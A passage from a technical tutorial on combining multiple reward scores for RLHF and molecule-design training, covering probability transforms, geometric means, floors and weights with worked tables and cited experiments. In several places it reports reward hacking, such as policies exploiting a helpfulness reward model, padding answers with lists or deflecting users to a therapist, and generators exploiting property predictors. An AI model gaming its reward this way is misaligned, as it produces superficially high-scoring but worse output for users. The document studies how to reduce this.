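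The conversion also makes the unit of the raw reward matter again. If a reward model's differences are twice as large as they should be, the odds are squared, so a true preference of 75% (odds of 3) becomes a score of 0.9 (odds of 9), and 25% becomes 0.1. Before multiplying, a developer can check on held-out pairs whether responses with a predicted win probability of 0.9 win about 90% of the time, and divide the raw differences by a constant if they don't.

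### Good on every quality at once

For several qualities, the natural goal is a response that is good on all of them, a logical AND. Separate reward models give the probability of being good on each quality, but these probabilities alone do not determine the probability of being good on all. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on the different qualities are independent. The probabilities can then be multiplied:

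$$P(\text{good on all}\mid x,y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad u=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The assumption allows helpful responses to be harmful more often than unhelpful ones. It requires only that, once the prompt and response are fixed, a judge's verdict on helpfulness carries no further information about the verdict on harmlessness. (This can fail, for example when two reward models measure overlapping qualities.)

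The tie described earlier, between a response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 and one with 0.45 and 0.99, shows how this differs from adding raw rewards. Measured from the reference, a Bradley-Terry reward is a logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so adding rewards multiplies odds:

| Response | Odds on each quality | Product of odds | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 9 and 9 | 81 | 0.81 |
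| (0.45, 0.99) | 0.82 and 99 | 81 | 0.45 |

Odds have no upper limit, so adding logits lets an excellent score on one quality offset almost any failure on another. Raising a probability from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by 11 but the probability by only 1.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the second response can never have more than a 45% chance of being good on both qualities.

The order of these two responses does not depend on the independence assumption. If two events each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of both is between 0.8 and 0.9, however they are related. For events with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, that probability is between 0.44 and 0.45. The assumption matters more when the products are close.

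### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method with small models from Google's PaLM 2 and T5 families. Their preference data came from Anthropic and contained about 44,000 pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, each with a human choice. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for reinforcement learning. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, the smallest PaLM 2 model they name, first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data. They trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty. They evaluated the results with a much larger T5 model, which was trained on the same preferences but not used to train the policy. In the single-quality tests, they also used a prompted PaLM 2 model as an evaluator.

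When training targeted one quality at a time, the transformed reward beat the raw reward according to both judges, at every distance from the starting policy. It also produced fewer outputs with very low or very high rewards. Models trained on the raw reward learned shortcuts, writing lists when trained for helpfulness and telling users to consult a therapist or lawyer when trained for harmlessness. The transformation greatly reduced both habits.

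In the combined test, Wang and colleagues compared an unweighted sum of the transformed rewards with a weighted sum of the raw rewards. For the weighted sum, they tried nine helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, which was 0.5 for best-of-k sampling and 0.6 for PPO. For the transformed rewards, they used the starting policy's median rewards as reference values in best-of-k, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for PPO. They said these choices were probably not optimal. A response won if the larger T5 model scored it above the starting policy's median on both qualities.

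The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum in both best-of-k sampling, with k up to 191, and PPO. The best-of-k result is clearer evidence about how to combine rewards, because transforming a single reward doesn't change how it ranks outputs. Any difference in what best-of-k selects must therefore come from how the two rewards combine. With PPO, the transformed sum had an advantage even when the policy had moved only a little from its starting point and reward hacking was rare. As the policy moved further, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened.

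The transformed sum also produced more balanced responses. Wang and colleagues compared policies at the same distance from the starting model and plotted the two rewards of each response. The two rewards were often similar under the transformed sum, while one was often much higher than the other under the weighted sum. In PPO, the weighted sum pushed harmlessness scores very high even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and the policy then exploited the helpfulness model more heavily to keep helpfulness scores up as well.

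The comparison may favor the transformed reward because the criterion for a win closely resembles it. In best-of-k sampling, that reward estimates the probability that a response beats the median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the test counts how often a response does so. A developer who cares about the average of each quality could rank the methods differently. The judge also learned from the same human choices as the reward models, so it may have missed faults it shared with them.

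An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference value alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, because a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the KL-penalised optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference value of zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. A reference value of zero can be impossibly high for one prompt and trivially low for another.

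The transformation also changes which KL penalty is suitable. Wang and colleagues needed smaller penalties to move the policy equally far, because the transformed reward flattens out once a response is good. They used β from about 0.014 to 0.11 for the transformed sum and from about 0.07 to 0.19 for the weighted sum with a helpfulness weight of 0.6. Comparing the two at the same β would therefore mean comparing policies at different distances from the starting policy.

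### Other ways to get scores between 0 and 1

A later test used the probability itself as the reward, without the logarithm. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations of a single reward, using PPO on a model with two billion parameters. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages σ(r − r_ref) over several reference outputs written by the starting model. A language model then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's, with a correction for length:

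| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference value | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid with reference outputs (PAR) | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented the near-total collapse seen with the raw reward but left the model slightly worse than before training. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, because very large values make it hard for PPO to learn to estimate future reward. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound, unlike the sigmoid itself. They also used a KL penalty of 0.005 in this comparison, about a quarter of the weakest penalty Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness with the transformed reward. Penalties are not strictly comparable across reward models, but the log-sigmoid might have done better with a stronger one.

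Versions with reference outputs consistently beat versions without them, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' ablation, and one reference output per prompt was enough for good results. The predicted preference matched the judge's win rate well until reward hacking began, so the scores could be read as probabilities until then. A PAR score therefore has the range and meaning needed for multiplication, although the experiments did not combine several qualities.

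Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the range, which gives numbers between 0 and 1. Using one minimum for all prompts does not remove shifts that differ between prompts. Taking the minimum separately for each prompt's group of outputs does remove them, but it can give a good answer a score of 0. If three good answers have rewards of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, their scores become 0, 0.5 and 1. The first answer's product is then 0 whatever its other scores are, even though its reward is only slightly lower than the others.

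Rewards can also be converted to ranks. *InfAlign* (2024) scores an output by the fraction of the starting policy's outputs for the same prompt that it beats, so an output that beats 48 of 64 samples would get about 0.75. *InfAlign* proves that any transformation that preserves the order of the raw rewards leaves this score unchanged. Shifting the rewards, changing their units or exaggerating the differences between them therefore has no effect. If the reward is continuous, the starting policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

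That even spread is a drawback when all the outputs are acceptable. Suppose a user asks how to bake bread, and the harmlessness rewards of 64 answers all lie between 5.0 and 5.1. The lowest gets a rank score near 0, which pulls the product close to 0 even though the answer is harmless. With a reference value of 5.05, its sigmoid score would be 0.49, almost the same as the best answer's 0.51. Ranks also stop at 1 once an output beats everything the starting policy writes, so further improvement doesn't raise the score. Rank scores suit a product best when the outputs for each prompt range from bad to good.

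### The Inada transformation

The transformed rewards of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, introduced earlier as a remedy for the weaknesses of plain addition, do not rely on probabilities. They take their name from the Inada conditions in economics, under which an extra piece of bread is worth a great deal to someone who has none and almost nothing to someone who has plenty. For a raw reward r and a threshold τ, the transformed reward is

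$$T(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r>\tau\\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

The threshold τ is the reward level that counts as satisfactory, γ controls how quickly further gains lose value above it, and b is the slope of the penalty below it. When γ is 1, the upper line becomes log(r − τ + 1). With γ = 0, b = 1 and τ = 0, the reward does not change. A small grid search selected γ = 1, b = 2 and τ = 0 for harmlessness, and the next table compares that setting with the log score. The slope is the gain per extra unit of raw reward.

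| Margin over the threshold or reference | Log score | Slope | Inada reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 | −8 | 2 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 below, 1 above |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

Both curves are steep at the bottom and flatten towards the top, so both focus training on the worst responses. The log score never exceeds 0, while the Inada reward with γ = 1 keeps growing. The main experiment also left the helpfulness reward untransformed, so enough helpfulness can still make up for any amount of harm. A response with a harmlessness margin of −4 loses 8 points, and a raw helpfulness reward above 8 would rank it above a response with zero on both. With two log scores, the same response totals at most −4.02, below the −1.39 of a response that just meets both references.

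The Inada threshold is also the same for every prompt, so it does not remove the arbitrary shifts of Bradley-Terry rewards. Wang and colleagues found a fixed reference harmful, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues got good results with τ = 0, possibly because the shifts were small in their reward models.

Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness win rate from 0.75 to 0.61, because 55% of those comparisons were ties, and leaves the helpfulness rate at 0.52. The ablation gave these results, with win rates that leave out ties:

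| Transformation of the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above, double slope below | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 |
| Logarithm above only | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 |
| Double slope below only | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 |

With only the logarithm, the model often dodged the question, which explains its very low helpfulness. With only the double slope, the model improved on both qualities, though less on harmlessness than with the full transformation. Results from the wider grid make these differences hard to interpret. Without the logarithm, increasing the slope from 2 to 3 lowered the harmlessness win rate from 0.65 to 0.25, although a heavier penalty on harm should make a model less harmful. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings, and a difference of 0.1 between two settings may be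 due to chance variation in training.

### Floors

A score of 0 makes the product 0 and has no logarithm, so programs often replace very low scores with a small positive number, called a floor. The floor sets the size of the penalty for a very low score. The table compares an output with two scores of 0.9 and a third at the floor to one with 0.9 on all three.

| Third score | Product | Geometric mean | Logarithm of the geometric mean |
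|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Floor of 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| Floor of 0.0001 | 0.000081 | 0.043 | −3.1 |
| Floor of 0.000001 | 0.00000081 | 0.009 | −4.7 |

The floor hardly affects the plain product, which puts the failed output about 0.72 or 0.73 below the good one. Under the geometric mean, the gap between the two outputs grows from 0.70 to 0.89 as the floor falls from 0.01 to 0.000001. On the logarithmic scale it triples, from 1.5 to 4.6. If the two outputs start out equally likely and β is 1, the optimum for the log reward makes the good output 4.5 times as likely as the failed one with a floor of 0.01, and 97 times as likely with a floor of 0.000001.

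A developer can choose the floor by deciding which outputs a failed one must never outrank. Suppose an output is acceptable if it scores at least 0.5 on each of three qualities, so the lowest acceptable product is 0.125. An output that fails one quality and is perfect on the other two has a product equal to the floor, so any floor below 0.125 ranks every failed output below every acceptable one. With five qualities, the floor has to be below 0.031. A much lower floor only enlarges the penalty without improving this ranking.

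A floor also preserves differences between failed outputs. Without one, outputs with scores (0.9, 0.9, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0) both get 0, so training does not favor the first. With a floor of 0.01, their geometric means are 0.20 and 0.07. However, replacing every score below 0.01 with 0.01 erases the difference between 0.001 and 0.009. The formula 0.01 + 0.99s keeps that difference and barely changes the high scores.

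Sigmoid scores never reach 0, but they can come very close. A response 10 units below the reference scores 0.000045, and its log score is −10. Reward models are trained on few responses this extreme and may score them inaccurately, so a floor is sensible here too. A floor of 0.01 gives the same score to every response more than 4.6 units below the reference. A developer may want an exact zero when an output fails a rule-based check that it must pass, such as whether a program runs, provided that the training reward is the product or the geometric mean and not its logarithm.

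## Choosing the weights

Once every score lies between 0 and 1, the developer must decide how much each quality should count. In a weighted sum, a weight sets how much each extra point of a score adds to the total. In a weighted geometric mean, the weights are exponents, and each one sets how much a given percentage change in a score changes the result.

### What an exponent means

The weighted geometric mean G satisfies log G = Σ wᵢ log sᵢ. Raising sᵢ by 1% adds about 0.01 to log sᵢ and 0.01 × wᵢ to log G, so G rises by about wᵢ percent. Suppose a developer trains a translation model on accuracy, with a weight of 0.75, and fluency, with a weight of 0.25. A 10% improvement in accuracy raises the combined reward by 7.4%, and a 10% improvement in fluency raises it by 2.4%. The effect is the same whether accuracy goes from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.8 to 0.88. *How Creative Are Large Language Models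 in Generating Molecules?* (2026) grades models with an equally weighted geometric mean, partly because it treats equal proportional changes alike.

The weights also fix the trade-off between the two qualities. If accuracy falls by a factor of k, fluency must rise by a factor of k^(0.75/0.25), or k³, to leave G unchanged. Halving accuracy therefore requires an eightfold rise in fluency. For example, G is 0.48 both when accuracy is 0.8 and fluency is 0.1, and when accuracy is 0.4 and fluency is 0.8. Because no score can exceed 1, an eightfold rise is possible only if fluency starts at 0.125 or lower. Under a weighted sum with the same weights, a gain of 0.3 in fluency always offsets a loss of 0.1 in accuracy.

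A developer can run this calculation backwards to find the weights. Suppose the translation's readers would accept half the accuracy only if fluency were four times as high. Then 2 raised to the ratio of accuracy's weight to fluency's weight must equal 4, so accuracy needs twice the weight of fluency, and the weights are 0.67 and 0.33.

Suppose the two scores must add up to 1. If accuracy is s and has a weight of 0.7, the weighted sum is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s, which is highest at s = 1. The logarithm of the weighted geometric mean is 0.7 log s + 0.3 log(1 − s). Its slope, 0.7/s − 0.3/(1 − s), is zero at s = 0.7, so the geometric mean is highest when each score equals its weight.

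| Weight of accuracy | Best output under the weighted sum | Best output under the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| 0.6 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 0.5 | all outputs tie | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.4 | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |

On this straight frontier, the best output under a weighted sum stays at one extreme until the weights cross 0.5, then jumps to the other. Under the geometric mean, the best output moves gradually as the weights change. If the frontier bulges outwards, the best output under the sum moves gradually too.

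### Zero scores and zero weights

A small weight reduces the effect of a low score, but a score of exactly zero still makes the combined reward zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. The table gives the factor by which one score multiplies the combined reward.

| Score | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
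| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who wants a quality to matter only a little therefore needs to set a minimum above zero for its score, as well as give it a small weight. *Tutorial*, an online guide to the molecule generator REINVENT 4, warns that a single score of zero makes the total zero regardless of the weight. It also recommends recording a failed calculation as a missing value. If a docking program crashes and the software records a 0, a molecule that may be good gets a total of zero.

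A weight of exactly 0 switches a reward model off, because any positive score raised to the power of 0 is 1. A score of 0 makes the whole product 0 at any positive weight, even 0.01, but can have no effect once the weight is 0. Most programming languages evaluate 0 to the power of 0 as 1, but a program that works with logarithms multiplies 0 by minus infinity and gets an undefined result. Removing the reward model is therefore safer than setting its weight to 0.

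For a rule-based check that returns 1 or 0, the size of the weight makes no difference, because raising 1 or 0 to any positive power leaves it unchanged.

### Weight and spread

A reward model has little influence if its scores barely vary, even when its weight is large. The table shows four answers to one prompt, with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Geometric mean |
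|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.61 |

Helpfulness has four times the weight, yet the geometric mean ranks the answers exactly by harmlessness. The reason is the spread of the log scores, whose standard deviation is 0.051 for helpfulness and 0.52 for harmlessness. Multiplying each by its weight gives what one can call the effective weight:

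$$\text{effective weight}_i = w_i \times \text{standard deviation of } \log s_i$$

A reward model's effective weight is how far log G moves when that model's score changes by a typical amount. It is 0.041 for helpfulness and 0.104 for harmlessness, so harmlessness has about 2.5 times the influence. Weights of 0.91 and 0.09 would make the two effective weights equal and rank answer C first. For a weighted sum, the same calculation uses the standard deviation of the scores themselves. Taking logarithms stretches differences between low scores, so a model that often gives very low scores has more influence in a geometric mean than in a sum with the same weights.

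The spread of each reward model's scores should be measured across several outputs for the same prompt, because training and best-of-k sampling compare outputs within a prompt. The spread also changes during training. Once the generator has learned to write harmless answers, the harmlessness scores bunch together near 1 and their effective weight falls. Under GRPO, a small weight can also fail to limit a reward model's influence, because when the other scores are tied, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies any small differences that remain.

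Equal effective weights are not always desirable. If all answers to a question about baking are harmless, their harmlessness scores differ mostly because of noise, which a larger weight would amplify. For Bradley-Terry rewards, a developer can also keep the weights equal and change the reference values, as Wang and colleagues did.

*Sample Efficient Generative Molecular Optimization with Joint Self-Improvement* (2026) tests different weights in a weighted sum of three properties: docking score (an estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein), ease of synthesis and drug-likeness. It first gives the properties equal spread by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The experiment used five target proteins and ten random seeds for each. Compared with equal weights, a docking weight of 0.25 produced a smaller proportion of hits on all five proteins, and a weight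 of 0.5 produced a larger one on four. A weight of 0.75 gave worse results than 0.5 on every protein, possibly because the other two properties then counted for too little. The best weight for a property can be well below the maximum even when that property is the main target.

### What the weights add up to

Multiplying all the exponents by the same number preserves the ranking but changes the strength of the reward. Suppose two outputs have geometric means of 0.6 and 0.5 with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the developer enters 2, 1 and 1 instead and the program uses them directly as exponents, the rewards become 0.13 and 0.06. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the KL-penalised optimum makes the better output 2.7 times as likely as the other with the original weights and about twice as likely with the larger ones. If the reward is the logarithm of the weighted product, the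 larger weights make the gap four times as large.

Many programs prevent this by dividing the exponents by their total. The formula in pumas' *Weighted Geometric Mean*, a documentation page for a scoring toolkit, is

$$G = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,w_i}\Big)^{1/\sum_i w_i}$$

If the weights are divided by their sum, weights of 2, 1 and 1 give the same result as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but every new component reduces the exponents of the existing ones. *Tutorial* therefore advises starting with as few components as possible. If one of several equally weighted scores is 0.1 and all the others are 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.30 with two scores, 0.43 with three, 0.58 with five and 0.72 with ten. A near-zero score that brings the reward close to zero when there are few components may hardly matter when there are many, although a score of exactly zero still makes the reward zero.

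Even a rule-based check can weaken the other scores in this way. If its weight counts towards the total, an output that passes the check has smaller exponents on all its other scores, which raises its combined reward.

### How REINVENT 4 scores a molecule

REINVENT 4 has a separate component for each property of a molecule. A transform maps the property's value to a score between 0 and 1, and the program then takes the weighted arithmetic or geometric mean of the scores. *Tutorial* describes four common transforms:

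| Transform | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Rises from 0 to 1 | Similarity to a known drug |
| Reverse sigmoid | Falls from 1 to 0 | Number of rotatable bonds |
| Double sigmoid | High inside a range, low outside it | Molecular weight from 200 to 500 |
| Step | 1 inside a range, 0 outside it | At most three stereocentres |

A step transform produces exact zeros, and each zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, whatever the transform's weight. The sigmoids fall off gradually, and their steepness determines how far the scores spread out.

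The sample configurations from Loeffler and colleagues show how much the transform matters. One is for finding molecules that bind to the protein PDK1, and it takes the geometric mean of two components, each with a weight of 1. The first is a docking score, where a more negative number means tighter predicted binding. A reverse sigmoid between −13.5 and −7 converts this score to a value between 0 and 1, so −10.25 becomes 0.5. The second is QED, a standard measure of drug-likeness that already lies between 0 and 1.

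In this case study, a molecule counted as a hit if its docking score was −8 or lower and its QED was at least 0.7. A molecule that just meets both criteria has a converted docking score below 0.5, so its geometric mean is below 0.59. Although the weights are equal, a small rise in its converted docking score raises the mean more than an equal rise in QED. After 50 training steps, 119 of the 6,400 generated molecules were hits. The case study did not include a run with the arithmetic mean.

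Another sample configuration has weights of 0.25 for drug-likeness, 0.25 for molecular weight, 0.1 for similarity to a reference molecule, and 0.79 and 0.21 for two measures of molecular shape. Dividing these weights by their sum, 1.6, gives exponents of 0.16, 0.16, 0.06, 0.49 and 0.13, so one measure of shape receives almost half of the weight.

Some requirements in REINVENT 4 work as filters outside the mean. Structural alerts check for unwanted chemical groups, such as two oxygen atoms bonded to each other, and multiply the total by 0 if they find one and by 1 otherwise. Reaction filters work the same way. The program skips the other calculations for a molecule that fails, which saves time when docking is slow. A milder option multiplies the total by a penalty factor when a molecule contains an unwanted substructure. According to a comment in one sample configuration, the alerts need no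 weight because they apply globally, though another sample gives them a weight of 0.79.

The training target is a molecule's starting log-probability plus the score times a constant, which Loeffler and colleagues set to 128 in their examples. A score of zero therefore does not push a molecule below its original probability, so the generator learns little from its failures early in a run.

### Two molecules compared

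Suppose binding has a weight of 0.5, and drug-likeness and solubility each have a weight of 0.25. Molecule A binds well but barely dissolves, while molecule B is mediocre on all three.

| Molecule | Binding | Drug-likeness | Solubility | Weighted sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

For molecule A, the sum is 0.4 + 0.175 + 0.025 = 0.60. The geometric mean is 0.8^0.5 × 0.7^0.25 × 0.1^0.25, or 0.89 × 0.91 × 0.56 = 0.46. A therefore ranks above B by the sum but below B by the geometric mean. With REINVENT's constant of 128, even A's small advantage of 0.05 under the sum corresponds to a training target that favours A by a factor of about 600 in relative probability, although an actual run only moves towards that target.

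Changing the weights can reverse either ranking. If binding keeps twice the weight of drug-likeness, the geometric mean ranks A first once the solubility weight drops below 0.16, and the sum ranks B first once it exceeds about 0.33. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce the geometric mean's choice between two particular molecules, but the weight needed depends on which molecules the generator produces.

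The two rules also favor different improvements to molecule A. Under the geometric mean, doubling its solubility score from 0.1 to 0.2 brings it almost level with B, while raising its binding score to 1 helps less, bringing the mean only to 0.51. Under the sum, the better binding would add 0.1 to the reward and the better solubility only 0.025.

If solubility is a strict requirement, the developer can take it out of the mean and use it as a multiplier. *MolScore* (Thomas, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2024) describes scoring software for molecule generators that can do this with any component. The software gives invalid molecules a score of 0. For valid molecules, it transforms the component scores to a scale from 0 to 1, combines them, and can then multiply the result by the score of any component the user chooses as a filter. With solubility as a filter, molecule A scores 0.77 × 0.1 = 0.08 and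 molecule B scores 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30. This raises the exponent on solubility from 0.25 to 1, so B's score is about four times A's instead of 1.2 times.

Thomas and colleagues also list versions of the sum and the product with automatic weights, alongside versions with weights set by hand. Automatic weights can save trial runs, but if they change during training, the combined reward can rise even though the molecules haven't improved. The developer then has to track the individual scores.

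For weights set by hand, *Tutorial* recommends starting with 1 for every component, scoring a test set of molecules without training, and looking at the distribution of each score. These scores are also enough to calculate the effective weights. After a training run, the developer can raise the weights of the properties that lag behind.

### Published comparisons in molecule design

Molecule designers often choose the geometric mean based on what the reward should measure, as *GuacaMol* (2018) does for some of its benchmark tasks and *MolRGen* (2026) does for its training reward. This reasoning does not establish whether training with a geometric mean produces better molecules.

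Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, tested this with language models of about seven billion parameters that rewrite a given molecule. The model must improve the properties that fall short, keep the others roughly as they are and preserve the molecule's structure. Gao and colleagues trained it with GRPO, giving every property the same weight. They evaluated it on five tasks with three or four properties each and 500 test molecules per task:

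| Training reward | Success rate | Strict success rate | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model improving on easy properties while getting worse on the rest. With another training method, which normalises each property separately, the arithmetic mean gave a success rate of 9.5%, compared with 37.3% for a smooth version of the minimum.

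The sigmoid scores raised the success rate by about nine percentage points with the same weights. A property that needs improvement scores 0.5 when the molecule reaches the target for that property, and the curve is steeper when the required change is smaller. Equal progress towards each target therefore earns a similar score, whatever the property's units, which brings the effective weights closer together.

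Suppose two properties need improvement and a third must stay the same. If the steepness is 5 divided by the required change, each of the first two properties scores 0.007 if it hasn't improved and 0.5 if it just reaches its target. The third scores 0.99 if it stays the same. A molecule that reaches only one of its two targets then has an arithmetic mean of 0.50 and a geometric mean of 0.15, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 for a molecule that reaches both. Missing one target therefore lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

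The experiment leaves out one important combination, the arithmetic mean of sigmoid scores. The gap between 24.2% and 48.9% therefore reflects changes in both the scaling and the combination rule, and better scaling alone might have closed much of it. The success criterion also requires every property to meet its condition, which favours a rule that works like a logical AND. The same property predictors provided both the training reward and the evaluation, so some of the gain could come from exploiting their errors.

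Tchagoue, Eglin and colleagues, in *Multi-Score Reinforcement Learning for High-Tg Polyimide Design*, found a less consistent advantage. They used an earlier version of REINVENT to design polyimides (heat-resistant plastics) that stay rigid above 750 kelvin. The main score came from a model that predicts the material's softening temperature. They combined it with one of four other scores, such as similarity to a known heat-resistant polymer, and tried several combining rules. They judged each run at its best training step, using their own rating, which gives the most weight to the number of new polymers.

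The geometric mean had the best average rating across the runs with two scores. With three scores, its rating was 2.65, compared with 2.10 for the arithmetic mean. But the arithmetic mean did better in one pairing, where the second score measured whether a polymer had chemical features typical of heat-resistant polymers. Its rating there was 2.46 with equal weights and 2.75 after tuning set the second score's weight to 0.2.

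The results of that tuning suggest that chance played a large part. With weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on the second score, the ratings were 2.75, 2.56, 1.59, 2.46 and 2.69. There is no obvious reason why 0.4 should be so much worse than the weights on either side. The drop at 0.4 is larger than the difference between the two means in the test with three scores.

A new rule, exp(−log s₁ · log s₂), received the highest rating, 2.91. Tchagoue and colleagues describe it as harsh on low scores, but it gives 0.78 to the pair (0.9, 0.1), whose arithmetic mean is 0.5. When one score is 1, the result is 1 for any positive value of the other, so the rule's success is not evidence for a veto. All the scores in this study also served the same goal, finding heat-resistant polymers, so one low score did not necessarily make a polymer useless.

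### Limits on where each predictor can be trusted

No choice of weights protects against a reward model that scores a bad output too high, because a geometric mean penalises only low scores. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called DyRAMO. The reward is the weighted geometric mean, with exponents scaled to sum to 1, if the molecule resembles the training data of every predictor, and 0 otherwise.

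Resemblance here is the molecule's highest similarity to any molecule in a predictor's training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each predictor has its own minimum, and a molecule that falls below any of them gets a reward of 0. In a search for cancer drugs that block the protein EGFR, the minimums were 0.66 for the predictor of blocking activity, 0.55 for metabolic stability and 0.43 for the ability to cross cell membranes. Suppose a molecule has predicted scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on these properties, and similarities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The equally weighted geometric mean of its scores would be 0.80, but its reward is 0 because its similarity for the membrane predictor, 0.40, is below 0.43.

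Setting these minimums is difficult. If they are too strict, there may be no molecule that satisfies them all, which makes every reward 0, while minimums that are too loose make the predictions unreliable. DyRAMO tries a set of minimums, runs a complete molecule search and rates the result by both the strictness of the minimums and the rewards of the best 10% of molecules. An optimisation algorithm then proposes the next set. The full search for minimums takes 40 such runs. DyRAMO guides the molecule generator with a tree search instead of retraining it.

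Without the limits, the predicted scores rose, but the molecules looked very different from the training data and from known EGFR drugs. With the limits, many molecules had the quinazoline core typical of EGFR drugs. When Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, the search still produced one of them, gefitinib. Both versions used a geometric mean, so the difference shows the value of the limits but not whether multiplying was better than adding.

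DyRAMO also lets users set priorities, but those that Yoshizawa and colleagues tested changed how reliable each prediction had to be, not the exponents. Giving priority to blocking activity raised its average minimum similarity from 0.53 to 0.63. A larger exponent would instead make a high predicted activity count for more, without making the prediction more reliable. The minimums become harder to satisfy as predictors are added, and in a test with 13 properties most of them had to be low.

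## Choosing between the product, its root and its logarithm

With equal weights, a developer who multiplies the scores can train the generator on the product, the geometric mean or the logarithm of either. All of these rank single outputs identically, so best-of-k sampling selects the same output whichever is used. Training, however, maximises an average over many outputs, and the choice can change which of two generators has the higher average.

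### Steady outputs and gambles

We can compare a policy whose outputs always score (0.5, 0.5) with one whose outputs score (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) the other half.

| Policy | Average product | Average geometric mean | Average logarithm of the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| (1, 1) or (0, 0), equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | −∞ |

The gamble beats the steady policy under the product and ties with it under the geometric mean. Under the logarithm, the gamble loses however rare the failures are. If the failures scored (0.01, 0.01) instead of (0, 0), the gamble's average logarithm would be −2.30, still worse than the steady policy's −0.69. The gamble would win only if the failures scored above (0.25, 0.25).

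The product favours gambles because n equal scores of s multiply to sⁿ, which rises faster as s grows. With five scores, a policy that gets all 1s half the time and all 0s otherwise has an average product of 0.5, while a policy that always gets 0.5 on each has a product of 0.03.

This kind of gamble arises when the success of an attempt is uncertain, for example when an ambitious program will either work perfectly or crash. The same arithmetic applies across prompts. Suppose a model scores (0.8, 0.8) on easy prompts and (0.2, 0.2) on hard ones. Raising both scores by 0.1 adds 0.17 to the product on an easy prompt and 0.05 on a hard one. The geometric mean gains 0.1 on either, and its logarithm gains 0.12 on the easy prompt and 0.41 on the hard one. Training on the product therefore concentrates on prompts the model already handles well, while training on the logarithm favors those it handles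 badly.

### Failed outputs under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and two outputs start equally likely. The good one scores 0.9 on both qualities, and the bad one scores 0.9 on the first and almost nothing on the second. The table shows the ratio of the good output's final probability to the bad one's.

| Reward | Bad output (0.9, 0.01) | Bad output (0.9, 0.0001) | Bad output (0.9, 0) |
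|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Product | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Geometric mean | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
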